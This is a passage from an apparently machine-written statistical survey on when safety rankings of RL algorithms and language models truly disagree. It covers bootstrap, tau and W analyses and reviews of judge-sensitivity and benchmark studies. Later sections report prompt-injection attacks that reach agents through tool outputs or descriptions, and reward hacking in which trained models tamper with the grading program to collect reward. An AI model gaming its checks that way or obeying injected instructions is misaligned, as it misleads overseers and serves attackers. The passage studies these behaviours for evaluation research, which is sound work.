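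If the two algorithms vary in similar ways, $r$ is the correlation between the two measures across runs of one algorithm. It is probably high for mean cost and CVaR, because the worst episodes count towards both. It may be low for final cost and peak cost if the peak comes early in training. Three runs are too few to estimate $r$, but a researcher can subtract each algorithm's average from its runs and pool the differences across algorithms.

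An observed reversal is weak evidence of a real disagreement by itself. Suppose $r=0.5$ and A is truly safer by one standard error on one measure and less safe by one standard error on the other. The estimates then show a reversal 69 per cent of the time, only about twice as often as when the algorithms are equally safe. If A is instead safer by one standard error on both measures, the estimates still show a reversal 19 per cent of the time.

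### Resampling whole runs

A better check starts by computing every measure from the same runs. The researcher then proceeds as follows:

1. For each algorithm, draw as many runs as it has, at random and allowing repeats. Each drawn run brings along its whole training curve and all its test episodes.
2. Recompute every measure from the drawn runs.
3. Record which pairs of algorithms change order between which measures.
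4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report how often each pair reversed.

Chan and colleagues use a similar procedure to put confidence intervals around an algorithm's average rank. They point out that for a measure defined on a single run, such as volatility, researchers can resample the computed values. A measure defined across runs, such as the CVaR of final performance, has to be recomputed from each new set of runs. To study reversals, researchers must also use the same resampled runs for every measure.

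The RepNoise and BECON scores from the previous section show why. On average, BECON did better after 20 passes through the attack data, and RepNoise did slightly better at the changed learning rate, so the ranking reverses if we treat the two attacks as two measures. We assume that each seed produced one protected model, which was then tested against both attacks. Three runs can be drawn with replacement in 27 ways for each defence, so we can list all 729 combinations instead of simulating.

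| Result in the resample | Same draw for both attacks | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| BECON safer under both attacks | 40% | 31% |
| RepNoise safer under both attacks | 23% | 14% |
| Reversal | 37% | 55% |

Drawing seeds separately for each attack exaggerates the disagreement, because RepNoise's very good first seed can be included under one attack and left out under the other, even though a model from that seed would have done well under both.

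The 37 per cent describes how much the result depends on which runs were sampled, not the probability that the reversal is real. If each of the two differences keeps its sign in at least 95 per cent of resamples, the reversal must appear in at least 90 per cent of them, so 37 per cent is far from convincing. The bootstrap also understates the uncertainty with so few runs, and even a share above 90 per cent would not replace a test.

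### Testing both differences

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that algorithm A is safer by final cost and algorithm B is safer by peak cost. Both halves of the claim must be true, so the researcher tests each with a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level and makes the claim only if both results are significant. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*, and its p-value is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

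The claim that two measures disagree needs no correction for having run two tests. If the claim is false, at least one half of it is false, and that half has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing its test, so the chance that both halves pass is also at most 5 per cent. A Bonferroni correction is needed when success on any one of several tests would count as a finding, but here both tests must succeed.

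Requiring both halves of a reversal to pass a test, with A safer on one measure and B safer on the other, makes real reversals harder to establish. If each half has an 80 per cent chance of passing and the estimates are independent, both pass only 64 per cent of the time. A positive correlation between the estimates lowers this a little further, because an error that makes A look safer on both measures makes one half more likely to pass and the other less likely. Raising the chance that both pass to 80 per cent takes roughly a third more runs.

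The exact permutation test from the previous section works for both halves of a reversal. With three runs per algorithm, its smallest one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. A reversal can reach that only if all three of A's runs are better than all of B's by one measure and worse than all of them by the other. For RepNoise and BECON, the one-sided p-values are 0.20 and 0.50, so the p-value for the reversal is the larger of the two, 0.50.

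The argument against a correction assumes that the researcher chose the pair of algorithms and the two measures beforehand. Suppose the researcher instead compares every pair among five algorithms that differ clearly in final cost but are equally safe by peak cost. In each of the ten pairs, the final-cost test almost always passes, and the peak-cost test has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The researcher should therefore expect an average of 0.5 false reversals per table, and will naturally write about any that appear. Using five measures instead of two gives ten pairs of measures, and so 100 combinations of algorithm pair and measure pair in which a false reversal could appear.

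A Bonferroni correction for every combination examined would deal with this, but it would require many more runs. Training new runs of the suspicious pair is often better. Because the researcher chose the pair before collecting the new data, they can test it on those data at the ordinary threshold.

Often only one of the two differences is significant. Suppose A is significantly safer by final cost, while B's peak cost is slightly but not significantly lower. The researcher has established the difference in final cost but knows little about the difference in peak cost, so the result doesn't show whether the two measures agree.

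### The same problem in medicine

Medical statisticians speak of a *qualitative* or *crossover interaction* when a treatment helps some groups of patients and harms others. In 1985 Gail and Simon distinguished this from cases where the effect varies in size but not in direction, which they considered usually less important in the clinic. Differences in size also matter less for safety measures, because if algorithm A is safer than B on both measures, a larger margin on one doesn't change which algorithm to choose.

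Their test divides the patient groups into those the treatment appears to help and those it appears to harm. It squares each group's effect, measured in standard errors, and adds up the squares on each side. The test establishes a crossover only if the smaller sum exceeds a critical value. With two patient groups, each sum has a single term, so the test, like the intersection-union test, requires two clear effects in opposite directions. *A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions* (1993) introduced an alternative, a range test based on the most extreme effects in each direction. With only two groups, it has the same requirement.

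The medical tests assume that the effects come from separate patients. *The FREQ Procedure*, from the statistical software SAS, for example, describes a version that compares risks within a separate table for each group. But safety measures computed from the same runs are not independent. With two measures, a positive correlation is harmless because errors then tend to push both differences in the same direction, making false reversals rarer. With three or more measures, Gail and Simon's critical values no longer apply without adjustment.

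### Kendall's tau, reversal rates and Kendall's W

With many algorithms it helps to have one number for how far two rankings agree. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of algorithms. A pair is *concordant* if both measures put it in the same order and *discordant* if they don't. With $n$ algorithms and no ties,

$$\tau=\frac{\text{concordant pairs}-\text{discordant pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The *pairwise reversal rate* is the share of discordant pairs, which equals $(1-\tau)/2$, so either can be computed from the other.

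Tetteh and Fleming tested five algorithms on PointGoal1. CPO ranks first by mean cost but fourth by CVaR, while the other four keep the same order relative to each other. CPO therefore swaps order with three algorithms, so three of the ten pairs are discordant and tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

With so few algorithms, tau is weak evidence of whether two measures really agree or disagree. Of the 120 possible orders of five algorithms, 29 have a tau of at least 0.4 with any given order, so two unrelated rankings would reach 0.4 about a quarter of the time. The problem is worse with three algorithms. The complete reversal on PointGoal2 has a tau of −1, but two unrelated rankings of three algorithms would be exact opposites one time in six.

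Tau can be high even when two measures disagree about which algorithm is best, the only disagreement that matters to someone choosing one. If the measures rank twelve algorithms identically except that the top two swap places, tau is 0.97. A low tau may also come entirely from near-ties. Five algorithms with costs between 20.0 and 20.4 could have opposite rankings on two measures even though the differences between them are too small to matter.

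The arccos formula gives a rough way to judge a reversal rate. In Tetteh and Fleming's main comparison, mean cost and CVaR ordered six of 24 pairs differently, or 25 per cent. Algorithms with no true differences would produce that rate if the correlation between the estimates were 0.71, which is quite possible for these two measures, so the rate alone is no evidence of real disagreement. The BCPPO experiments had five reversals in 105 pairs. Algorithms with no true differences would produce that rate only if the correlation were 0.99, so it is more likely that most of those algorithms really did differ, in the same direction on both measures.

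Kendall's $W$ extends the idea to any number of rankings. Give each algorithm a rank under each of $m$ measures, add up its ranks, and let $S$ be the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their average. Then

$$W=\frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)},$$

which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every algorithm has the same total. On PointGoal1 the totals are 5 for CPO, 3 for TRPO-Lagrangian, 5 for SAC-Lagrangian, 7 for FOCOPS and 10 for PPO-Lagrangian. Their average is 6, so $S$ is 28 and $W$ is 0.70.

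That $W$ suggests much better agreement than a tau of 0.4, but both describe the same rankings. For $m$ unrelated rankings, $W$ averages $1/m$, which is 0.5 for two measures and 0.1 for ten, so readers need to know how many rankings were compared to interpret it.

### Which of the PointGoal1 reversals could be real

Tetteh and Fleming give no spread between runs for the five algorithms, so nobody can test the three reversals from the published averages. Their results on four other navigation tasks give an idea of the likely spread. On those tasks, the standard deviation of CVaR across three runs was between 18 and 139, with a median of 58.

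These standard deviations use the number of runs as the divisor. For two algorithms with three runs each and equal spread, the standard error of the difference in averages therefore equals the standard deviation. A one-sided t-test at the 5 per cent level requires a difference of at least 2.13 standard errors. The last column shows how small the standard deviation would have to be for the difference to pass this test.

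| Pair | Gap in mean cost | Gap in CVaR | Largest standard deviation at which the CVaR gap passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian | 28 | 29 | 14 |
| CPO and SAC-Lagrangian | 29 | 23 | 11 |
| CPO and FOCOPS | 33 | 5 | 2 |

None of the three swaps would pass even with a standard deviation of 18, the smallest on the other tasks. The swap with TRPO-Lagrangian is the best candidate for a real disagreement. By the sample-size formula from the previous section, detecting its 29-point gap in the tail would take about 94 runs per algorithm at the median standard deviation. The swap with FOCOPS would take more than 3,000, and its 5-point gap is only a fifth of the budget, so it would hardly be worth detecting.

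All three reversals depend on CPO's average CVaR of 139, so they are not separate findings. If the CVaR of one of CPO's three runs had been 90 points lower, that average would be 109, all three reversals would disappear, and tau would be 1.

### Reversals in predictions from hospital records

The safety studies rarely publish the run-by-run results needed for these checks, but two studies from other fields show what reversal rates and rank correlations can and can't establish. In *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, Pollet and McDermott (2026) compared twelve algorithms that predict events such as kidney injury or death from hospital records. For each of two datasets, they used ten clinically meaningful tasks and ten generated by picking an event and a time horizon at random. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who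 has the event above one who doesn't.

Pollet and McDermott count reversals between tasks, but reversals between measures can be counted the same way. Twelve algorithms make 66 pairs, so ten tasks give 660 comparisons. They count a reversal whenever a pair's order on one task differs from the order of its averages over all ten. The reversal rate was 8.3 and 10.9 per cent on the random tasks of the two datasets, and 15.2 and 16.7 per cent on the clinical tasks.

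Near-ties account for some of these reversals. On the random tasks of the larger dataset, MEDS-Tab-large, which uses decision trees, and the neural network MOTOR-FT both averaged 0.9514. MEDS-Tab-large ranks first by a margin too small to show in four decimals, but MOTOR-FT scored higher on seven of the ten tasks. Those seven count as reversals and make up about an eighth of the total for the random tasks. If MOTOR-FT had had the slightly higher average, this pair would have contributed three.

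Pollet and McDermott interpret the higher rate on clinical tasks as a sign that different algorithms suit different clinical problems. Noise could explain part of the difference, since they accepted clinical tasks with as few as 40 patients in the smaller outcome group, compared with 150 for the random tasks. By their rule of thumb, the standard error of an AUROC can be nearly twice as large with 40 patients in that group as with 150.

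Some better evidence comes from the six clinical tasks that exist in both datasets. The rankings of the algorithms were more alike when the task was the same (an average tau of 0.60) than when the six were mismatched (0.44, p = 0.02), a difference that pure noise would be unlikely to produce. Compared with all mismatched tasks, however, the advantage shrinks to 0.06 and its confidence interval includes zero.

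Pollet and McDermott computed their confidence intervals by resampling both patients and tasks 2,000 times and recalculating the averages each time. They used each sample of patients for every algorithm and every task in a dataset. Because of the cost, they didn't repeat the training, so the intervals apply only to these particular trained models, and another seed might reverse some of the pairs.

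The study also found a tau of only 0.61 between the random tasks of the larger dataset and the clinical tasks of the smaller one. But the same algorithm came first in both and the same three came last, so most of the disagreement was in the middle of the table.

### Mean, minimum and maximum in image generation

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained the same image generator 25 times with different seeds. They generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each trained model and scored every set with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower scores are better. They then ranked the 25 runs by the mean, the minimum and the maximum of their ten scores. The three rankings differed, and the run with the best mean did not have the best minimum.

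The reshuffling of Dufour and colleagues' 25 runs between the mean and minimum FID rankings is probably mostly noise. Their conclusion that a benchmark reporting the best of several scores measures something different from one reporting the average is true in general, but they found that the ten scores spread about equally widely in every run, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. If so, the expected minimum is the same distance below the mean in every run, and with unlimited data the two rankings would be practically identical. Neighbouring runs differ in mean FID by only 0.07 on average, while chance moves the minimum of ten scores by about 0.08, so many neighbours will swap places by chance alone.

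They also found that a second version of FID, which uses a different network to analyse the images, ranked the runs almost exactly as the first did under each of the three summaries. This doesn't rule out luck, because both versions scored the same runs, and a lucky set of images can score well on both.

Another disagreement in the same study looks real. Dufour and colleagues scored the 25 models again with guidance, a setting that pushes each image towards its requested category, and tuned its strength for each set of images. The correlation between the ranks with and without guidance was 0.73, and eight models moved by at least five places. Without guidance, each model's average has a standard error of about 0.04, compared with a spread of 0.44 between models. With guidance, the figures are about 0.01 and 0.05. If the two rankings had truly been the same, errors of this size would have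 left the correlation at about 0.98.

The study also used Kendall's $W$ to test whether some initial networks are better than others. Dufour and colleagues combined ten initial networks with 15 different draws of the other random choices in training, then ranked the ten by mean FID under each draw. The 15 rankings had a $W$ of 0.41. Unrelated rankings would average 0.07, so there is some real agreement. But the network with the best overall average came first in only five of the 15 rankings, and most of the ten were in the top three under some draws and the bottom three under others.

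## Language-model safety rankings that change with the judge, the test settings or the benchmark

Safety evaluations of language models mostly compare finished models, not training algorithms. An evaluator sends each model a list of prompts and reports the *harmful-response rate*, the share of answers that count as harmful. Like mean episode cost, this rate averages very different outcomes into one number. But while a simulator counts collisions by a fixed rule, a person, or more often another language model, has to judge whether an answer is harmful.

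### How a harmful-response rate comes about

Suppose a benchmark has $n$ prompts and the evaluator draws $k$ answers to each. A judge gives answer $j$ to prompt $i$ a verdict $y_{ij}$, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The harmful-response rate is

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}y_{ij}.$$

Each part of the formula involves a choice that can change a ranking. The prompts determine which kinds of harm count and how heavily. A model that refuses every request for malware but reproduces song lyrics will score well or badly depending on how many prompts concern copyright.

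A model's answers depend on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each next word. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable word, so evaluators who use that setting usually draw only one answer per prompt. The verdicts on those answers depend on which model is the judge, its instructions and how unreadable verdicts are handled. Averaging the verdicts then counts all harmful answers as equally bad.

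Two evaluators who use different prompts may be testing different kinds of safety, so their rankings can differ and both be right. But if two judges score the same answers using the same definition of harm and their rankings differ, at least one judge has made mistakes.

### Average risk and repeated attempts

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to prompt $i$. The average of the $p_i$ is the risk on one attempt. If somebody sends the same prompt $k$ times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer, averaged over prompts, is

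$$R_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Suppose model A has a 2 per cent chance of failing each time it answers a prompt, whichever prompt it is. Model B always fails on 5 per cent of the prompts and never fails on the rest.

| Attempts per prompt | A | B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% | A |
| 2 | 4.0% | 5.0% | A |
| 3 | 5.9% | 5.0% | B |
| 10 | 18.3% | 5.0% | B |
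| 100 | 86.7% | 5.0% | B |

A is safer than B if each user asks once, but less safe if an attacker can keep trying. B's failure rate doesn't rise with repeated attempts, because B fails every time on some prompts and never on the others.

An evaluation with one answer per prompt cannot distinguish model A, which fails 2 per cent of the time on every prompt, from model B, which always fails on 2 per cent of prompts. Both have the same expected score, but after 100 attempts per prompt, A is expected to have failed at least once on about 87 per cent of prompts and B on 2 per cent. At temperature zero, A could score 0, because when a harmful answer has a probability of only 2 per cent, the model will probably give a safe one.

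Even ten answers per prompt are too few to estimate the risk over 100 attempts with this formula. A would give ten safe answers to about 82 per cent of the prompts. An evaluator who put the observed failure shares into the formula would estimate the risk at 18 per cent instead of 87.

### The same answers under different judge instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. Six models answered each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, once at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4-6 then judged all the answers under 12 sets of instructions, all of which defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. The instructions asked for either a claim-by-claim assessment or an overall verdict, and either gave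 the judge an expert persona or did not. Each of these four combinations had three wordings.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Most of this variation came from the wording of the judge's prompt. The judge gave DeepSeek V3 a rate of 20.3 per cent when the prompt began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness", and 37.5 per cent for the same answers when the prompt asked it to "determine whether AI responses contain harmful content".

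The order of the models changed much less than the rates. Kendall's tau between the rankings from two sets of instructions averaged 0.89. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 sets, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it. In the published figures, GLM-5 and Sonnet changed order under two sets and Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet under one, with gaps of no more than 1.8 points. With 400 prompts, a rate of 16 per cent has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so none of these swaps is convincing by itself.

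Zhang also resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted how often at least two sets of instructions ranked a pair of models differently. This happened in 83.6 per cent of resamples for GLM-5 and Sonnet and 67.9 per cent for Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet. Nearly equal models meet this criterion easily, because only one of the 12 sets has to differ from the rest. By the same count, GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 swapped in 51.5 per cent of resamples. Only DeepSeek V3's last place is stable, although Zhang describes both ends of the ranking as stable.

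There is better evidence that the judging method changes the size of a gap between models. GLM-5's rate was almost 4 points above Sonnet's on average when the judge assessed answers claim by claim, but the two models were tied when it gave an overall verdict. Sonnet was judging its own answers, which could also have affected its position.

The large shifts in the rates are a bigger problem for anyone comparing figures from two papers. DeepSeek V3 had a higher rate than GLM-5 under all 12 sets of instructions. But if one paper tested DeepSeek V3 with the most lenient set (13.3 per cent) and another tested GLM-5 with the strictest (26.6 per cent), DeepSeek V3 would look twice as safe.

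Copyright accounts for most of the disagreement. The rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across the instructions, and the rate for any other category by at most 5.4. Since copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, it could explain about 10 of the 12 points of variation in the six models' average rate. Whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is harmful depends partly on what safety means, and a small change in wording can change the answer without the evaluator noticing. Zhang had no human labels, so could not say which instructions were most accurate.

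In a second experiment, three judge models split the 12 sets of instructions between them, and the mean tau fell to 0.74. GLM-5 did all the judging that used the third wordings, which had produced the highest rates even with Sonnet as judge. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the judge model from that of the wording.

### Prompt format, temperature and scoring

Evaluators also choose how to present a question and how to score the answer. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) varied these choices for three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. On four of their five benchmarks, they tried 48 combinations of prompt template, number of worked examples, temperature and scoring method.

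Their test for a pair of models counts the combinations in which the first model scores higher, $N_+$, and those in which the second does, $N_-$. With $|C|$ combinations in all, the flip rate is

$$\rho_{\text{flip}}=\frac{\min(N_+,N_-)}{|C|}.$$

If the flip rate is zero, none of the tested combinations reverses the pair's order, although some may produce a tie. If it is above zero, an evaluator can get either order by choosing the settings.

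All six possible orders of the three models occurred on XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The pair of models whose order flipped most often appeared in its less common order in 14 of the 48 combinations. One of the six orders appeared only when the evaluators sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, while the other five also appeared without that setting.

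This shows how much freedom an evaluator has, but not that the settings favour different models. The test counts any difference in score, even a difference of one prompt out of 295. If the three models were equally good and each combination ranked them independently at random, the chance of seeing all six possible orders would be more than 99.9 per cent. Li and colleagues call the flip rate descriptive and make no claim beyond the combinations they tested.

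They also checked whether the order depended on the choice of questions, using three random subsets of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The order stayed the same under all four combinations they checked. But each subset contained 80 per cent of the original questions, so the scores would vary less than half as much as they would with new sets of questions.

TruthfulQA had the highest flip rate of the five benchmarks across all 48 combinations, and one pair of models appeared in its less common order in 23 of them. Part of this came from mixing two scoring methods. One scores the answer the model writes, and the other compares the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed list of answers. All 12 combinations that used probabilities ranked the models identically. Among the 36 that used written answers, the highest flip rate was still 36 per cent. A model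 can assign the highest probability to the right option and still write something else, so the two methods measure different abilities under the same benchmark name.

Of the five evaluation studies discussed here, *SafetyRepro* is the only one that describes drawing repeated answers from the models. At temperatures above zero, Li and colleagues used five seeds and averaged the scores. Averaging makes each score steadier but doesn't measure the risk over repeated attempts.

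### Two routes for the same attack

A model that uses tools, such as an email program or a banking service, can encounter malicious instructions in the material it handles, which is called *prompt injection*. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four groups of tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. They put the same malicious text in either a tool's output or the tool's description and kept everything else the same. All models ran at temperature zero.

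Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9 per cent) changed order depending on whether the attack came through tool outputs or through descriptions. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was only 0.10, and two unrelated rankings would reverse about half of the pairs. The attack succeeded against Gemini-3-Flash 8.8 per cent of the time through tool outputs and 74.6 per cent through descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9 and 6.8 per cent.

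Noise can't explain differences this large. A statistical model of the 6,830 attempts also fitted far better when it allowed each language model to respond differently to the two routes, although the exact significance level is doubtful because attempts that share a task are not fully independent. A model's weakness also tended to carry over to new tasks. The route that was worse for a model on three groups of tasks was worse on the fourth in 76.9 per cent of cases (confidence interval 59.6 to 92.3 per cent).

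Using the worse of the two routes for each model, rather than testing tool outputs alone, raised the measured success rate by 9.1 points on average. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of that average, and the median increase was only 1.4 points.

The ranking of defences can also depend on the measure. Sakib and colleagues tested three defences with three models on the banking tasks. Repeating the user's request in the prompt reduced the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1 to 10.4 per cent, but attacks through descriptions succeeded slightly more often (54.6 per cent, up from 51.1). A filter that withholds tools stopped every attack by either route, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 64.6 to 27.1 per cent.

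### Different benchmarks, different kinds of safety

Two benchmarks can use the same name for metrics that measure different things. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and found many such cases. "Safety score" can mean never leaking forbidden information on one benchmark and a weighted rating of medical answers on another. A high refusal rate is good on harmful prompts but bad on harmless ones. Solanke gives examples but doesn't count how often this happens.

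*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), by a different research group, reports tests of 12 models on four benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools. AgentHarm measures whether a model carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure vulnerability to prompt injection. ODCV-Bench measures whether a model breaks rules or ethical constraints to reach a performance target. The table shows five of the 12 models, and higher figures mean less safe behavior.

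| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6% | 55% | 0% | 33% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

For the 11 models with complete results, Li and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) and conclude that the four rankings are essentially unrelated. W averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings, so 0.10 is unusually low. The treatment of ties may be one reason. Ten of the 11 models scored 0 on InjecAgent and the other failed one case in 50, so this benchmark hardly ranks them. Giving tied models equal ranks and applying the standard correction raises W to about 0.19.

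A more serious problem is that Li and colleagues' AgentDojo scores may be reversed. Sakib and colleagues tested two of the same models on AgentDojo and found that the attack, when placed in tool outputs, succeeded 0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4 and 42 per cent against GPT-OSS-20B. Li and colleagues report 100 and 55 per cent, which become 0 and 45 when subtracted from 100. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus the "security" score, which would reverse the scale if the software records a successful attack as 1.

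The two studies used different set-ups, so this comparison does not prove an error. But an error would change the conclusion, because with the AgentDojo scores reversed, W becomes about 0.56 (p near 0.01) and the four benchmarks agree reasonably well. Li and colleagues cite the similar rankings across AgentDojo's groups of tasks as evidence that the high scores are genuine, but those rankings would be just as similar to one another if the scale were reversed.

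In one reversal that does not involve AgentDojo, Llama 4 Maverick did worse than Grok 4.20 on InjecAgent but better on ODCV-Bench. InjecAgent attacks succeeded 42 per cent of the time against Llama and 2 per cent against Grok. On ODCV-Bench, Llama broke constraints in 16 per cent of cases and Grok in 67 per cent. The two models' 95 per cent confidence intervals are far apart on both benchmarks. Both benchmarks can be right, because resisting injected instructions and respecting constraints under pressure are different kinds of safety. W does not include this pair because Llama had no AgentHarm result.

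### When clinicians prefer the less safe model

Many leaderboards rank models by which of two answers people prefer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a ranking with safety ratings. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 choices between two answers to a medical question, without knowing which models had written them. They also rated the answers for harmlessness on a scale from −2 to 2, where −1 or −2 counted as a failure.

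GPT-OSS-120B ranked first by clinician preference but had a harmlessness failure rate of 18.0 per cent, compared with 7.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second. The two were almost tied on preference, as their scores imply that clinicians would choose GPT-OSS-120B in about 52 per cent of direct comparisons. Across the 12 models in the published results, preference rank and failure rate are practically unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.06.

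The models did not answer the same questions, so this is not a controlled comparison. The failure rate was 1.4 per cent in reproductive health and 31.2 per cent in pathology, so a model given more pathology questions would look less safe even if its answers were equally good.

The choices between pairs avoid this problem because both answers respond to the same question. In the 5,162 comparisons where both answers were rated, clinicians chose the answer they had rated less harmless only 4.0 per cent of the time. In another 42 per cent, they gave both answers the same harmlessness rating. Clinicians' choices therefore often didn't reflect safety but rarely went against it, which is a weaker finding than the contrast between 18.0 and 7.2 per cent suggests. Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and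 harmlessness did.

### Peak and final harm in post-training

*Post-training* turns a language model trained on general text into an assistant or improves it at particular tasks. Harmful behaviour can rise and fall during this stage, just as a robot's episode cost can during training.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports one harmful behaviour, *reward hacking*, both at its peak and at the end of training. In reward hacking, a model obtains reward without doing the task. The models were rewarded when a program accepted their answers to arithmetic puzzles, but they could also tamper with the program or the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues first trained the models on examples, about 1.2 per cent of which showed such cheating, and then applied reinforcement learning.

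Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began reinforcement learning with cheating rates near zero. The rates peaked at 80 to 90 per cent during training but were over 96 per cent in the final evaluation, which was separate from the evaluations made during training. Temperature probably explains most of the difference, since the finished Qwen2.5-7B model cheated 96.3 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 85.0 per cent at temperature 1. The training curves are also rolling averages, which lowers their peaks. Peak and final harm are therefore comparable only when both are measured at the same temperature and with the same smoothing.

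In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent showed cheating. After reinforcement learning, all three versions cheated about 80 per cent of the time, but those trained on more cheating examples started cheating earlier. The 5 per cent version cheated least over the whole of training, although the three tied on the final rate.

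These experiments compare models and training data, not algorithms, so they don't show whether two post-training algorithms would rank in one order by peak harm and the reverse by final harm. It is unclear how many other studies from 2025 or 2026 report both peak and final harm.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared algorithms in about 240 training runs, but measured accuracy, not harm. On school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 38.7 per cent with SimPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and 54.4 per cent with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates good answers. The order reversed at 7 billion parameters, where SimPO scored 85.8 per cent and supervised fine-tuning scored 76.4 per cent.

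Much of that reversal depends on how the evaluation software reads the answers. In the main results, an answer counts only if it follows a prescribed format. Under a more lenient rule, SimPO's score at 7 billion parameters falls by 4.9 points to 80.9 per cent and the score for supervised fine-tuning rises by 3.9 points to 80.3 per cent, which leaves them almost equal.

Li also found a software fault that had made supposedly independent runs identical. He fixed it and repeated experiments with the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, but the published spread between runs at 7 billion parameters is still 0.0 for both methods. Those 7-billion-parameter runs are probably copies of one run, so they don't show how much either method varies between seeds.

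## Choosing which measure decides, and when to leave algorithms unranked

When two measures really disagree about which algorithm is safer, someone has to choose which one to rely on, based on how people will use the trained system. A company that trains a robot in a simulator and tests it before sale has different worries from one whose robot learns in a warehouse full of people.

### From the decision to the measure

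| Situation | Measure that should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training in a simulator, release after testing | Final cost | Only the released policy can hurt anybody |
| Learning on real equipment or with real users | Accumulated violation and peak cost | The training itself does harm |
| Irreversible harm | CVaR | Good episodes can't make up for a terrible one |
| One training run, no test before use | Cost of the worst runs | The user may get one of them |
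| Many small harms that money can repair | Mean cost | The total bill depends on the mean |

When an algorithm learns on real equipment, accumulated violation suits harm that adds up, such as wear on a gearbox. Peak cost suits harm that occurs past a threshold, such as a motor burning out above a certain load.

Ray and colleagues prefer cost rate to accumulated violation because equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk, whether or not the cost exceeds the budget. But they also defend budgets by arguing that, below some level, reducing cost further no longer makes a system meaningfully safer, which is a reason to prefer accumulated violation. In the invented example from the first section, algorithm A has the lower average cost over training and algorithm B the lower accumulated violation. The choice between them depends on whether cost within the budget does any harm, as it would if every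 contact bruised somebody.

For irreversible harm, a limit on the mean is too weak, because a few disastrous episodes can fit within it.

The worst runs matter most to a user who can't test policies before deploying them. If one run in five produces an unsafe policy, a user who trains once and deploys the result has a 20 per cent chance of deploying an unsafe one. A user with a reliable test can discard the failures and train again, and needs 1.25 runs on average to get a safe policy.

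The mean is the right measure for harms like scuffed parcels. A's final policy has a cost of 200 in a tenth of its episodes, so its total over 10,000 episodes would be about 200,000. B's has a cost of 30 in every episode, so its total would be 300,000. A's harm is concentrated in fewer episodes, but if the episodes are independent, the standard deviation of its total is only 6,000. This argument fails if the people harmed are never compensated.

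The table omits volatility because that measure adds information only when the stopping point is uncertain. Suppose one run's cost alternates between 10 and 30 while another's stays at 20. Their cost rates are equal, but Ray and colleagues consider the oscillating run clearly less desirable. If the team stops at a planned moment and tests the final policy, however, final cost already describes that policy, and accumulated violation and peak cost describe the harm during training. If training might end at any moment, the oscillating run has an even chance of leaving a policy with a cost of 30, which is over budget. If the team can keep and retest every checkpoint, the oscillation helps because it offers a policy with a cost of 10.

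Many projects fit more than one row. A robot might train in a simulator and then keep learning after release, so both its final cost and its later violations matter. The team then needs a rule for combining measures.

### Limits first, reward second

Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, with this rule for comparing trained agents:

1. Every agent that fails to satisfy the constraint is strictly worse than every agent that satisfies it.
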